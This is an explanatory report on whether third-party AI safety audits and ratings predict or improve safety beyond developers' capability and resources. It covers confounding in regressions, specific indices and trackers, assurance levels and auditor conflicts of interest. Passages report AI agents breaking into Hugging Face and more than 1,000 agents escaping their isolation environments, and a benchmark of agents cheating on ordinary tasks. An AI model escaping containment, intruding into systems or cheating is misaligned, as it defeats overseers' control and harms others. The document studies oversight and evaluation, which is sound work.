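# Do third-party AI safety audits and ratings add value beyond developer capability and resources?

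## What would it mean for an audit or rating to add value?

In a third-party AI safety audit, a body outside an AI developer examines the developer's systems or practices against stated claims or standards. A safety rating is a published grade or score that compares developers, or their models, on safety. Raters may have inside information or may use only public information. Interest in both audits and ratings comes from concern about companies judging their own work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for audits to become routine at companies that build "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models no more than a year behind the best. Auditors would get deep access to non-public information and examine the whole company as well as its models. In ordinary use, "audit" also covers lighter exercises such as pre-deployment external testing, where outsiders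 test a model before its public release.

Even if the developers with the best grades also have the safest models, the grades may add no information beyond the developers' wealth. A rich developer can hire a large safety team, pay for round-the-clock monitoring, write the policies that raters look for and make staff available to auditors. Its money could produce both the good grade and the safe model, with nothing else connecting the two. In that case, anyone could have guessed the ranking from a list of developers ordered by wealth.

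Answering this question requires separating capability, resources and outcomes. Capability is how well a model performs general tasks, as measured by benchmarks or a combined index. Resources are a developer's money, staff and computing power, including what it could spend on safety, whether or not it does. The outcome is whatever the audit or rating should predict or improve, such as resistance to misuse or the rate of harmful incidents. Capability and resources tend to rise together because money buys capability, but two developers with the same budget can still release models of quite different ability. It isn't obvious in advance whether greater capability improves or worsens the outcome, since a more capable model might follow its safety training more reliably but might also do more damage when it fails.

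### Three claims that come apart

"Adds value" can mean at least three things here:

1. The predictive claim: someone who already knows a developer's capability and resources can forecast its outcomes better after seeing the rating.
2. The causal claim: outcomes are safer because the audit took place.
3. The decision claim: someone who learns the result, such as a buyer, an insurer or a regulator, chooses better than they would have chosen without it.

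These three claims are easy to conflate. Brundage and colleagues make the causal claim and the decision claim in a single sentence. They expect well-run audits to improve safety and security outcomes, and to let people invest in and deploy frontier AI with more confidence. Both are forecasts about an auditing regime that mostly doesn't exist yet. Evidence for one would not be evidence for the other, because any of the three claims can be true when the other two are false.

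A rater who never contacts developers could still read their published policies closely and be good at spotting which of two equally rich companies is the careless one. Its grades would then help predict carelessness beyond what the companies' resources show. But if the companies ignored the grades, they would be no safer, and if customers had no alternative supplier, the grades would not change their choices either.

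Now imagine that every developer must undergo the same audit. The developers know what the auditors will look for, so they fix the faults beforehand. The auditors find nothing, and everyone passes. Outcomes have improved across the board, so the causal claim holds. But a grade that every developer gets can't help anyone predict which developer is safer, and it gives no outsider a reason to pick one over another. (You could object that the developers' own decisions improved. They did, but because an audit was coming, not because of anything that anyone learned from the result.)

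The decision claim can also hold on its own. Suppose a hospital wants to buy an AI system but doesn't know how much computing power each developer owns or how its models score on benchmarks. A rating that only restates resources is worthless to an analyst who already has those figures. But if richer developers do make safer models, the hospital chooses better with the rating than without it, even though the rating adds no information beyond capability and resources and no developer has changed anything in response. The people whom Brundage and colleagues expect to rely on audits (users, policymakers, investors, insurers) are often in a similar position.

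The kind of work an outside body does affects which claim it could support. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, sorts third-party assessment into three functions. In "confirmation", assessors check the developer's own tests and reasoning, for instance by re-running an evaluation. In "robustness" work, they apply their own methods, including attempts to get past the safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. In "supplementation", they provide expertise or staff that the developer lacks. Confirmation that finds no errors mainly supports the decision claim, because it lets a regulator believe a result the developer already had. Robustness work is more likely to produce new information and so to help with prediction. It also makes models safer if the developer fixes the problems the assessors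 found.

Supplementation is an awkward case because the outside body is itself a resource that the developer borrows, and a richer developer could perhaps have hired the same people. If the borrowed experts make the model safer, the causal claim is true, but because of their expertise rather than because they came from outside. That alone would not be enough to support an argument for independent scrutiny.

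### The regression, and what goes wrong when a variable is missing

The usual tool for testing the predictive claim is a regression, an equation that a statistician fits to data on many developers:

outcome = a + b(rating) + c(capability) + d(resources) + error

Let higher values of the outcome mean safer. The number *a* is a baseline. The number *b* is the difference in outcome that we should expect between two developers one rating point apart whose capability and resources are the same; *c* and *d* work likewise for the other two variables. The error term collects everything else. If *b* is zero, the rating has no incremental predictive value, meaning that it does not improve the prediction of outcomes for someone who already knows capability and resources. (This is for straight-line relationships; a rating could in principle matter only among, say, the very largest developers, and the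 equation as written would blur that.)

If a researcher leaves resources out, the regression will still return a coefficient on the rating, but it will be the wrong one. Statisticians call the error omitted-variable bias. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives its size as a product of two numbers:

b without resources = b + d × m

Here *m* is how much resources rise with each extra rating point among developers of equal capability. Better-rated developers have more resources (*m*), and more resources lead to safer outcomes (*d*). When the equation leaves out resources, the rating's coefficient therefore includes the safety gain from those extra resources.

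Leaving resources out causes no bias if resources make no difference to the outcome once the rating and capability are accounted for, or if the rating is unrelated to resources once capability is accounted for. The bias comes only from the part of resources that capability doesn't already account for, so if capability tracked resources almost perfectly, leaving resources out would cause little bias.

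Controlling for resources could also increase a rating's estimated value. Large developers have more users, more products and more people trying to misuse their models. If the outcome is a raw count of incidents, developers with more resources might have worse outcomes. In that case *d* would be negative, and a regression that leaves out resources would make a useful rating look useless.

### A worked example

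In an invented example, the rating correlates 0.7 with safety and 0.8 with resources across a set of developers, and resources correlate 0.7 with safety. The example omits capability to keep the arithmetic short.

Taken alone, the rating explains 0.7 squared, or 49%, of the variance in safety, and someone selling the rating would presumably quote that figure. But resources alone also explain 49%. The question is how much the two explain together. Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, a methods paper on nutrition research, use the standard formula for two predictors, which gives here:

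(0.49 + 0.49 − 2 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.64) = 0.196 / 0.36 ≈ 0.544

Developer resources and the rating together explain about 54% of the variance. The rating explains about 49% on its own, but it adds about 5 percentage points for someone who already knows the developers' resources.

Another way to express this result is the partial correlation, which is the correlation between the rating and safety after removing from each the part that resources explain. Resources leave 51% of the variance in safety unexplained. The rating accounts for 5.4 of those 51 points, or 10.7%, and the square root of 0.107 gives a partial correlation of about 0.33. It's easy to misquote these figures, because the 5.4 points are a share of all the variance in safety, while the 10.7% is a share of the variance that resources leave unexplained.

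The bias formula also holds. With every variable scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the fitted equation has *b* = 0.39 and *d* = 0.39, with *m* = 0.8. Without resources in the equation, the rating's coefficient becomes 0.39 + 0.39 × 0.8 = 0.70, so resources account for nearly half of the original 0.70.

If the variables are normally distributed, a partial correlation of 0.33 means that when two developers have identical resources, the one with the higher rating is the safer of the two about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. When two developers are picked at random, without matching their resources, the figure is about 75%. A government department choosing between two equally rich suppliers might well find the 61% worth paying for. But a partial correlation of 0.33 is hard to detect. It takes about 38 developers to reach significance at the conventional 5% level, and with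 ten developers nobody could distinguish it from chance.

If the rating in this example were only a noisy measure of resources, its correlation with safety would be 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The actual correlation is 0.7, so the rating contains some information about safety that resources don't. Resources add only 5 points to the rating, just as the rating adds only 5 points to resources. About 44 points are common to both, and the correlations don't determine how to divide them. A sceptic who attributes them all to resources is making a causal assumption, which may be right but needs support from outside these correlations.

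### From prediction to cause

To test the causal claim, we'd like to know what would have happened to the same developers without the audit. Suppose audited developers average 4 serious incidents a year and unaudited ones average 10. If the audited developers would have averaged 5 without the audit, then the treatment effect, the change caused by the audit itself, is one fewer incident a year. The other five incidents in the gap are a selection effect, a difference between the two groups that existed before any audit. Nobody can observe the average that audited developers would have had without the audit, so researchers use regression controls to try to estimate it.

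The factors a study should control for depend on whether it is testing prediction or causation. A test of prediction should control for whatever the person using the rating already knows. A test of causation should control for confounders, the factors that affect both who gets audited (or well rated) and how safe the outcome is. These lists can differ a lot. For example, no outsider can measure well how much a company's leaders care about safety. If a rating picks that up, it predicts better, and this may be exactly why it is useful. But it is a serious problem for the causal claim, because leaders who care may both invite auditors and build safer models, whether or not an audit takes place.

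*Linear Model and Extensions* gives a version of the bias formula that lets a researcher calculate how strong such an unseen factor would have to be to explain away an estimated effect. If the 0.39 from the invented example is read as the causal effect of a better audit grade, an unseen factor that explained about 29% of the leftover variation in grades, and the same share of the leftover variation in safety, would be enough to reduce that effect to zero.

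Controlling for everything is also wrong, because a control can remove the effect we are trying to measure. Suppose an audit leads a developer to spend an extra $20 million on safety, each $10 million prevents two incidents a year, and the audit does nothing else. The audit's true effect is four fewer incidents a year. But a regression that controls for safety spending compares audited and unaudited developers *that spend the same amount on safety*. Those developers have the same number of incidents, so the estimated effect is zero.

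A variable like this, on the path from cause to outcome, is a mediator. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2020) lists it among the "bad controls", variables that push an estimate further from the truth when a researcher adds them. In a worked example from a 2021 paper on the causal-analysis software *DoWhy*, the true effect is 10, but an analyst who controls for the mediator gets zero with a narrow margin of error, and nothing in the output would reveal the mistake. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because confounding and mediation are statistically identical, as *Equivalence of the Mediation, Confounding and Suppression Effect* (MacKinnon, Krull and Lockwood, 2000) explains. In both cases, adding the third variable shrinks the coefficient by the same product of two slopes. This corrects the estimate if the spending led to the audit but distorts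 it if the audit led to the spending, and the researcher needs information from outside the data to know which happened.

Choosing which cases to study can lead to the same mistake. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) gives the example of estimating the effect of education on wages using only people who have jobs, when education also affects who has a job. An AI researcher who looks only at released models runs a similar risk. If audits help shaky models become releasable, the audited group will contain more shaky models than the unaudited group, whose shaky models were never released, and the audits will look worse than they are. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) makes the equivalent point about medical trials, where a treatment that saves lives leaves more weak patients among its survivors.

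Dropping safety spending from the equation doesn't solve the problem either, because spending may be both a confounder and a mediator. Developers that already spend heavily on safety may be more willing to accept an audit, and the audit may then raise their spending further. *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"* (2026) examines the practices of including and omitting such a variable in studies that follow groups over time. Including it is valid only if the treatment didn't affect it, and omitting it is valid only if it has no bearing on how outcomes would have changed without the treatment. Safety spending plausibly fails both conditions.

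A better option is to control for safety spending before the audit, which the audit can't have changed unless the developer raised it in anticipation. Even then, a fast-growing company might have increased its safety spending later without an audit. Timing matters for other resources too. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to encourage investment in AI. If they're right, a developer's funding two years after an audit is partly a result of the audit, so the analysis should control only for earlier funding.

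Timing alone doesn't determine which variables to control for, though. Cinelli and colleagues show that controlling for some variables measured after the treatment is harmless, while controlling for some measured before it makes the estimate worse. Suppose a developer was audited because the auditor happened to have free staff that quarter, which has nothing to do with the developer's safety. Controlling for the auditor's workload would remove this accidental variation in who gets audited. The remaining variation would come from developers' choices, and any hidden confounding would make up a larger share of it.

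### When the control is a poor measurement

All of this assumes that the researcher can measure resources accurately. Outsiders more often have a rough proxy, such as an estimate of computing power or a headcount, and controlling for it removes only part of the confounding.

*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) shows this with simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. The two have a correlation of 0.49 over 120 days, only because both rise with temperature. Controlling for recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt left a highly significant correlation of 0.33, because those ratings had a reliability of only 0.40 (60% of their variation was noise). The spurious correlation appeared in 92% of 10,000 runs of the simulation.

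The same problem could affect the invented example, where a partial correlation of 0.33 remained after controlling for resources and looked like the rating's own contribution. Suppose the measure of resources had a reliability of 0.8, which Westfall and Yarkoni describe as conventionally acceptable for a psychological scale. The true correlations of resources with the rating and with safety would then be about 0.89 and 0.78, higher than the observed ones. Their product is 0.70, which equals the full correlation between the rating and safety. A modest amount of noise in the measure of resources is therefore enough to explain the entire 5-point gain, even if the rating contributes nothing.

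A larger sample makes this worse, because it gives the researcher more power to detect the remaining spurious association along with any real effect. A noisier measure of the confounder leaves more confounding behind, unless the analysis assumes that the control and the variable of interest are always equally noisy. Zoh and colleagues traced Westfall and Yarkoni's finding that false positives peak at middling reliability, rather than at the lowest, to that assumption. They add that researchers may sometimes do better to spend money on measuring the confounder than on measuring the variable of interest. For AI ratings, that would mean getting good figures on developers' budgets before trying to refine the grades.

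## What do today's AI safety audits and ratings examine?

What an audit or rating can add beyond a developer's resources depends first on what the assessor can see. Some raters read only what companies publish. Others test a released model, as any customer could. A smaller group gets privileged access, such as testing a model before its release, and a few assessors see internal company records. Brundage and colleagues reviewed practice as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users.

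More access lets an assessor check company claims it would otherwise have to trust. It also makes the assessor more dependent on the company, because only the company can grant that access.

### Public documents

SaferAI, a non-profit that researches risk management, rates developers' safety frameworks, the public documents in which a company says which dangers it will look for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. SaferAI's indicators cover how the company identifies risks, whether it sets measurable thresholds that trigger a response, which mitigations it plans, and who inside the company is responsible. Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, first published in October 2023, scores how much developers disclose about their models. Neither rating involves testing a model, and a company with an excellent framework could keep a high SaferAI rating without following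 it.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has a broader scope. The institute is a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The Summer 2026 edition of its index grades nine companies in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for extreme risks from future systems), governance and accountability, and information sharing. Staff collected evidence on 37 indicators, up to 3 June 2026, from model documentation, research papers, policies, press reports and benchmark results. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then reviewed the evidence and gave letter grades in the domains that matched their expertise. The institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, on a scale where A+ is 4.3 and F is 0, and then averages the six domain scores into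 an overall grade.

Reviewers choose how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. One reviewer might grade current harms mostly on benchmark scores, and another mostly on lawsuits over deaths. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't estimate the grades' reliability in the usual way, by calculating how closely reviewers agree. Random noise in a rating tends to weaken its correlation with other measures, so a study could find no link between the grades and safety just because the reviewers disagreed with each other.

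The institute also acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It can't easily tell whether a company is doing little or just disclosing little. For example, companies rarely disclose what they spend on protecting their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, so the institute can't assess that spending for its index.

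In July, after the index's cut-off date, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks without supervision) broke into the software platform Hugging Face. According to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026), independent researchers have since discovered further incidents that they say OpenAI knew about and kept quiet. If any of those happened before June, reviewers who relied on public documents and the company's own survey answers could not have counted them.

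### Which indicators would money raise?

The 37 indicators mix things that a company writes down or signs, things that it pays for, and things that its models do. They divide roughly as follows:

| What a company needs for a good mark | Number of indicators | Examples | Would more money raise the mark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good documents, disclosures and processes | 21 | Safety framework; whistleblowing policy; signature on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | Only a little |
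| Activities that cost money | 11 | Tests for dangerous capabilities; bug bounties; safety research | Yes, if the company chooses to spend it |
| Well-behaved models | 5 | Scores on four sets of safety benchmarks; record of serious incidents | It could go either way |

Some of these placements are debatable. The privacy indicator, counted among the 11 here, covers both a company's policies and its technical protections, and the incident indicator covers both what went wrong and how the company responded. Moving either one would not change the overall breakdown much.

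Most of the 21 indicators on documents and processes cost little to meet compared with training a frontier model. A poor company can sign a code of practice as easily as a rich one. Large companies have more staff to write policies and fill in surveys, but these indicators probably reflect willingness more than wealth, so the index could predict something that resources don't. However, because the indicators are cheap to meet, a company can also earn these marks without doing much about safety.

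Resources should matter most for the 11 costly activities. A rich developer can run a controlled trial of how much its model helps people to cause harm, which a developer with a small budget can't easily do. But money alone doesn't guarantee that a developer will run one. The Future of Life Institute found that none of the nine companies had run such a trial on the flagship model that the index covered.

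The effect of money on the five behaviour indicators is harder to predict. A developer can pay for more safety training and get better benchmark scores, but a rich developer also has more users, which can lead to more serious incidents on its record.

The overall grade is a plain average of six domains, so how the indicators are spread across domains matters more than how many there are. Safety frameworks, governance and information sharing cover only documents and processes, and make up half the grade. Risk assessment and existential safety make up another third, and mostly cover activities that cost money. All five indicators of model behaviour are in the current-harms domain, so model behaviour can account for at most a sixth of a company's grade.

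SaferAI's ratings are also not independent confirmation of the index. The institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and used SaferAI's evidence, although its own reviewers did the scoring. If the two ratings agree about a company's framework, that may be partly because the raters looked at the same material.

### Tests of released models

Testing a model avoids relying on what its developer has written. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) introduced a Safety Index that rates models rather than companies. The index combines four public evaluations with one that Artificial Analysis developed to test whether a model still refuses when users try common ways of getting around its refusals.

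Artificial Analysis gives each model both harmful requests and harmless ones on the same subjects, because a model that refused everything would get the top score if the index counted only refusals of harmful requests. The index averages the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests answered, with more weight on the first. If that weight were 70% (an invented figure) in an ordinary weighted average, a model that refused every request would score 70. A model that refused 90% of harmful requests and answered 95% of harmless ones would score 91.5.

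The first version covers only harms that almost everyone condemns. It omits bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement, and privacy, where much depends on context. It also leaves models' harmful use of software tools for a later version, so a good score is little evidence of how a model behaves as an agent.

The index's scores for closed and open-weight models measure different things. A closed model runs only on its developer's service, often with classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights and run it on their own computers. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developer's service, so their scores reflect the model and any protections around it. It runs open-weight models itself without safety classifiers, so their scores reflect the model alone.

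Artificial Analysis wants to know what a determined wrongdoer could get from each model, and this is a reasonable way to find out, because such a person would not install a classifier. It is a poor way to find out which developer trained its model more carefully, or which model would be safer for a company that adds its own filters. Classifiers also cost money to build and run, so some of the gap between closed and open-weight models may reflect spending on the service around the model.

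A second set of model tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, appeared in the same week. The AI security company Gray Swan runs the tracker, which has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Some benchmarks measure how well a model's safeguards hold when people seek help with chemical or biological weapons. Others measure how agents behave, such as how often an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported large differences in how models behave as autonomous agents.

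Not every model is tested on every benchmark. The two weapons benchmarks have results for 54 models, but only 20 models have results on cheating. GPT-6.2 Astra has 16 results, while GPT-6.2 Sol, another OpenAI model with a report dated the same day, has nine. A comparison of two models should use only the benchmarks on which both have results.

Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they don't end up in training data. Four of the five evaluations that Artificial Analysis uses are public, so developers could train on the questions, deliberately or by accident, and get scores that overstate how well their models behave elsewhere. Keeping questions private reduces that risk but prevents outsiders from checking their quality.

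Even a sound test may reveal little about how a model behaves outside it. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative beyond the specific settings tested (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Anka Reuel of Stanford University, a co-author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, added that each step from a single model to a whole system, and then to several interacting agents, introduces more sources of variation.

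### Privileged access to models

Outside testers who can use only the released version of a model can't always tell whether it is unable to do something dangerous or merely refuses. Leading developers avoid this problem in their own tests by using "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual training to refuse. Outside testers need the developer's cooperation to use such versions or to test a model before release.

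The main organizations that get such cooperation include two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. AISI and CAISI have tested models before release. Brundage and colleagues report that a small but growing number of collaborations with government institutes have gone beyond querying the model. In some, testers have seen the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before an answer) or internal company documents. Access to models' internal workings remains very limited.

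How much time testers get matters as much as what they see. Failing to get past a model's safeguards in two days is much weaker evidence that the safeguards work than failing for two months. But outsiders often can't find out how long the testers had. Brundage and colleagues found that developers usually arrange testing through confidential contracts and have substantial influence over its timing and scope. System cards, the documents that developers publish about their models, often omit details of outside tests and sometimes don't name the testers.

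The term "pre-deployment" can also be misleading, because companies often use a model internally before releasing it. OpenAI, the only company to tell the Future of Life Institute how its external testing relates to internal use, said the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. The testing therefore preceded public release but could not prevent harm during those weeks or months of internal use.

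### Company records and AI Assurance Levels

An assessor has to look inside a company to learn whether it follows its own policies, and Brundage and colleagues make this a condition of auditing. They define frontier AI auditing as verifying a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. For example, an auditor might verify how much computing power a developer used to train a model and evaluate whether the developer's security meets an industry standard. An audit needs both parts because a company that promises very little could keep its promises and still fall short of the standards.

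By this definition, the ratings from the Future of Life Institute, Artificial Analysis and Gray Swan are not audits. Pre-release testing usually isn't either, because it rarely covers the company's own practices. Brundage and colleagues want company-wide audits that would also cover computing hardware and decision-making, since a model can cause harm even if the company only uses it internally. Auditors would look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, failures of information security, and social effects such as emotional dependence on AI. When Brundage and colleagues checked this list against the 300 latest entries in a public database of AI incidents, it covered all of them except those that did no great harm or involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars.

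Since some audits deserve more trust than others, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

- **AAL-1** is the peak of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. The paper recommends this level as a starting point for all frontier AI.
- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a fuller assessment of risks across the company. It is a near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art.
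- **AAL-3** would give more assurance than AAL-2, but it is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.
- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either.

An assurance level indicates how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, not how safe the developer is. An AAL-2 audit could conclude with high confidence that a company is careless. Researchers studying whether audits predict safety should therefore record the level and the result separately. They should also expect the level to be related to the developer's resources, because higher levels will usually cost more and take longer.

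According to the paper, METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models was one of the first AAL-1 audits. METR examined the company's own risk assessment, whereas most outside testers evaluate only a model. METR and Redwood Research also went beyond testing when OpenAI invited them to investigate the Hugging Face attack. NPR reports that they found more than 1,000 agents had escaped environments meant to isolate them from each other and from the internet over several months. Nobody could have learned that by testing a released model. However, the investigation took place after the damage, while an audit is supposed to find such weaknesses beforehand.

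Even the best current AI assessments lack features that are standard in other industries, according to Brundage and colleagues. Their paper compares AI assessments with food and product testing, aviation, penetration testing (in which a company pays security experts to attack its systems) and financial auditing. AI assessments are usually done once, although developers keep changing their systems and often don't give assessors access to test them again. Few examine safety culture or how a company makes decisions. Methods vary widely, and the field has few agreed standards for them. The paper also discusses failures in the older industries, including those of the financial auditors of Enron and Wirecard.

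Some of the paper's co-authors work for METR and Apollo Research, which both evaluate AI models, so they might benefit from more demand for audits. But their criticism also applies to their own employers' work, which makes it more believable than praise would have been.

### Who pays, and who controls publication?

A developer that dislikes an assessor's conclusions can refuse access next time. It may also be paying the assessor. In late September 2026, six large technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House document pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The pledge is voluntary, and no uniform rules govern outside evaluators. NPR describes a lopsided balance of power between evaluators and the companies, and potential conflicts of interest.

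For its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute changed its survey to ask companies about these conflicts. Two questions now cover each outside evaluator's relationship with the company, including financial ties, governance ties and any dependence on it for business. The institute can therefore credit a company for using many evaluators and judge their independence separately. The index notes that payments from Google DeepMind and OpenAI limit the independence of their outside testing, and that other companies disclosed little about whether their evaluators were free to publish. All of this information comes from the companies, and those that didn't answer the survey gave none.

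Gray Swan rates models made by its own customers, although the headline of Whitehead's article calls its tracker "independent". In a press release about its latest funding round, Gray Swan (2026) says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta use its services. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* adds Google DeepMind, xAI and ByteDance to the list of customers. It also reports that Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which gives him a governance tie to one of the companies whose models Gray Swan rates.

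These ties could bias the results in either direction. Gray Swan has a reason to please the developers that pay it, but it also sells software that blocks harmful requests and answers, so it could gain from publicity about weak safeguards. None of this shows that its figures are wrong, and the tracker's website includes an independence policy. But outsiders can't rerun the benchmarks to look for bias, because the test questions are private.

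Artificial Analysis also worked with industry, developing the list of risks behind its index with Nvidia and Microsoft and with support from more than 20 other organisations, including Gray Swan. These partners helped choose which harms the first version covers. Nvidia and some of the other partners also build AI models. They may simply know which harms worry customers most, but they also have an interest in which harms count.

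The Future of Life Institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but some indicators in its index reward agreement on policy. One records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably. A company that runs its current systems very carefully could lose marks for disagreeing with the ban. Another indicator records whether the company answered the institute's own survey.

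Assessors who depend on a developer for access can still speak out. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who took part in the investigation at OpenAI, wrote afterwards that the Hugging Face attack felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. But this was one case, and the attack was already public, so it doesn't show what would happen if an assessor found something that only the developer knew about.

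Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that standard contracts stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. They also want waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and new ways to pay for audits so that auditors depend less on the companies they examine. Without such protections, rich developers could get better results for reasons unrelated to safety if they hire more evaluators and evaluators are lenient with their clients. More tests or reviewers would not average out this error, because it would consistently favour the developers with the most money.

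## Who gets audited or rated, and how does that distort comparisons?

The AI developers that have an audit or a rating are not a random sample. An assessor picks which companies to look at, and those companies decide whether to cooperate and often influence which model and which risk the assessor examines. The assessor or the company then decides what to publish. Each of these choices can make the link between ratings and safety look stronger or weaker than it is.

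### Picking the companies

The Future of Life Institute chooses companies for its AI Safety Index mainly by capability. For the Summer 2026 edition, it looked for companies that had released the most capable models, or had done so in the past and were still investing in new ones. It judged capability by the models' rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard, on 11 April 2026. It also requires at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia.

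The institute included nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the Chinese developers Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and France's Mistral. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time, but the institute kept it for one more edition because it was still investing in research towards superintelligence. Mistral is new to the index and is the only European company.

We can learn little from a sample like this about developers further from the frontier. Such a sample can also shrink correlations, an effect statisticians call range restriction. Suppose the correlation between rating and safety is 0.6 across all developers, with both measures scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The rating then accounts for 0.36 of the variance in safety, and other factors account for 0.64. Now suppose a researcher studies only a group whose ratings have half the standard deviation.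 One rating point still goes with the same difference in safety, but the rating accounts for only a quarter as much variance, 0.09, because variance is the square of the standard deviation. The other factors still contribute 0.64, so the rating's share is 0.09 out of 0.73, or about 12%. The correlation is the square root of that share, about 0.35.

The rating is as good as it was before, but the lower correlation makes it look much worse. The relationship is also harder to detect, because a correlation of 0.6 reaches significance at the 5% level with 12 developers, while one of 0.35 needs 32. If the relationship is a straight line, the regression coefficient *b* doesn't shrink in this way, although its estimate becomes less precise. Researchers who compare ratings across differently chosen groups should therefore report *b* as well as the correlation.

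The institute's nine companies may not have an unusually narrow spread of grades. Their overall scores run from 0.33 to 2.66, and most smaller developers would probably get Fs, so adding them might even reduce the spread. But the institute selects companies directly for capability, and among companies at or near the frontier, capability probably explains less of the variation in safety than it does among developers in general. That could make a rating look like a better predictor of safety than capability.

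Companies included as exceptions to the capability rule also strongly affect the results in such a small sample. DeepSeek and Mistral took the bottom two places in the index. If a study found that grades rose with capability, much of the evidence might come from these two companies, one kept in for its research investment and the other included under a regional rule.

### Refusing access, and how to score silence

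Companies can also decline to help the assessor. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the institute's survey, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Every company that answered scored higher overall than every company that didn't, although Z.ai beat Alibaba Cloud by only 0.01. The average score was 1.83 for companies that answered and 0.58 for those that didn't.

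Careful companies may simply be readier to answer, in which case the gap existed before the survey. But answering can also raise a company's grade, because the company can get credit for good practices that it hasn't published. Sixteen of the survey questions are about whistleblowing policies, for example, and whistleblowing accounts for three of the four governance indicators. The indicator for answering the survey could itself move the overall score by at most about 0.07, if reviewers weighted the ten information-sharing indicators equally. This is a small part of the gap between the two groups, but it is seven times the distance between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. (Answering doesn't guarantee a good mark: Z.ai got an F for governance, while Alibaba Cloud got a D-.)

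xAI's result shows how hard it is to separate what a company does from what it discloses. xAI had answered the previous survey, but this time it didn't, and its overall grade fell from a D to an F. One of the institute's criticisms is that there is no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. But the survey has a section on safety teams, so in declining to answer it xAI also declined to supply some of that evidence. It may well have no such team. DeepSeek's grade also fell from a D to an F, and Z.ai's fell to a D- even though it answered, so silence is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

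Assessors face a dilemma when companies won't share information, as Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research describes in a post on the forum LessWrong. Giving these companies bad scores puts pressure on them to open up, but the scores then mix secrecy with danger, so outsiders can't take them at face value. A company can also tell its own staff, who know more than the assessor, that the assessor has no idea what is going on. AI Lab Watch, a rating project by Zach Stein-Perlman, initially rated Google's security poorly because Google disclosed little about it. According to Shlegeris, some people at Google DeepMind said this made the project less credible or less usable.

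Alternatively, the assessor can make a best guess. This avoids marking down a safe company for being secretive, but it gives companies a reason to keep quiet if their practices are worse than outsiders suppose. Shlegeris leans towards trying the harsher policy of assuming the worst, though he expects it may be hard to get others to accept the resulting assessments.

In principle, giving silent companies a best-guess score could lead to the same result as giving them a bad one. Suppose four companies' security deserves marks of 80, 60, 40 and 20, and an assessor gives any silent company the average of 50. The two best companies disclose to raise their scores. The assessor notices that only weaker companies are staying silent and lowers the guess to 30. Now the company that deserves 40 discloses too, and the assessor can work out that the last one deserves 20, so the best guess for that company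 is both low and accurate.

Silence is not a reliable sign of poor safety if companies have other reasons to keep quiet. A company may withhold details of its security because they would help attackers, or it may not have the staff to fill in surveys. An assessor who marks companies down for silence would then penalize some companies with good safety practices.

Giving silent companies low scores and scoring them by best guess cause different problems for a study of whether ratings predict safety. Low scores make the rating partly a measure of disclosure, and if big companies have more people to handle paperwork, they also strengthen the correlation between ratings and resources. Best guesses raise the ratings of the least safe silent companies towards the middle, which weakens the correlation between ratings and safety. Raters could reduce both problems by recording "not disclosed" separately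 from the grade, or by giving a silent company a range of possible grades.

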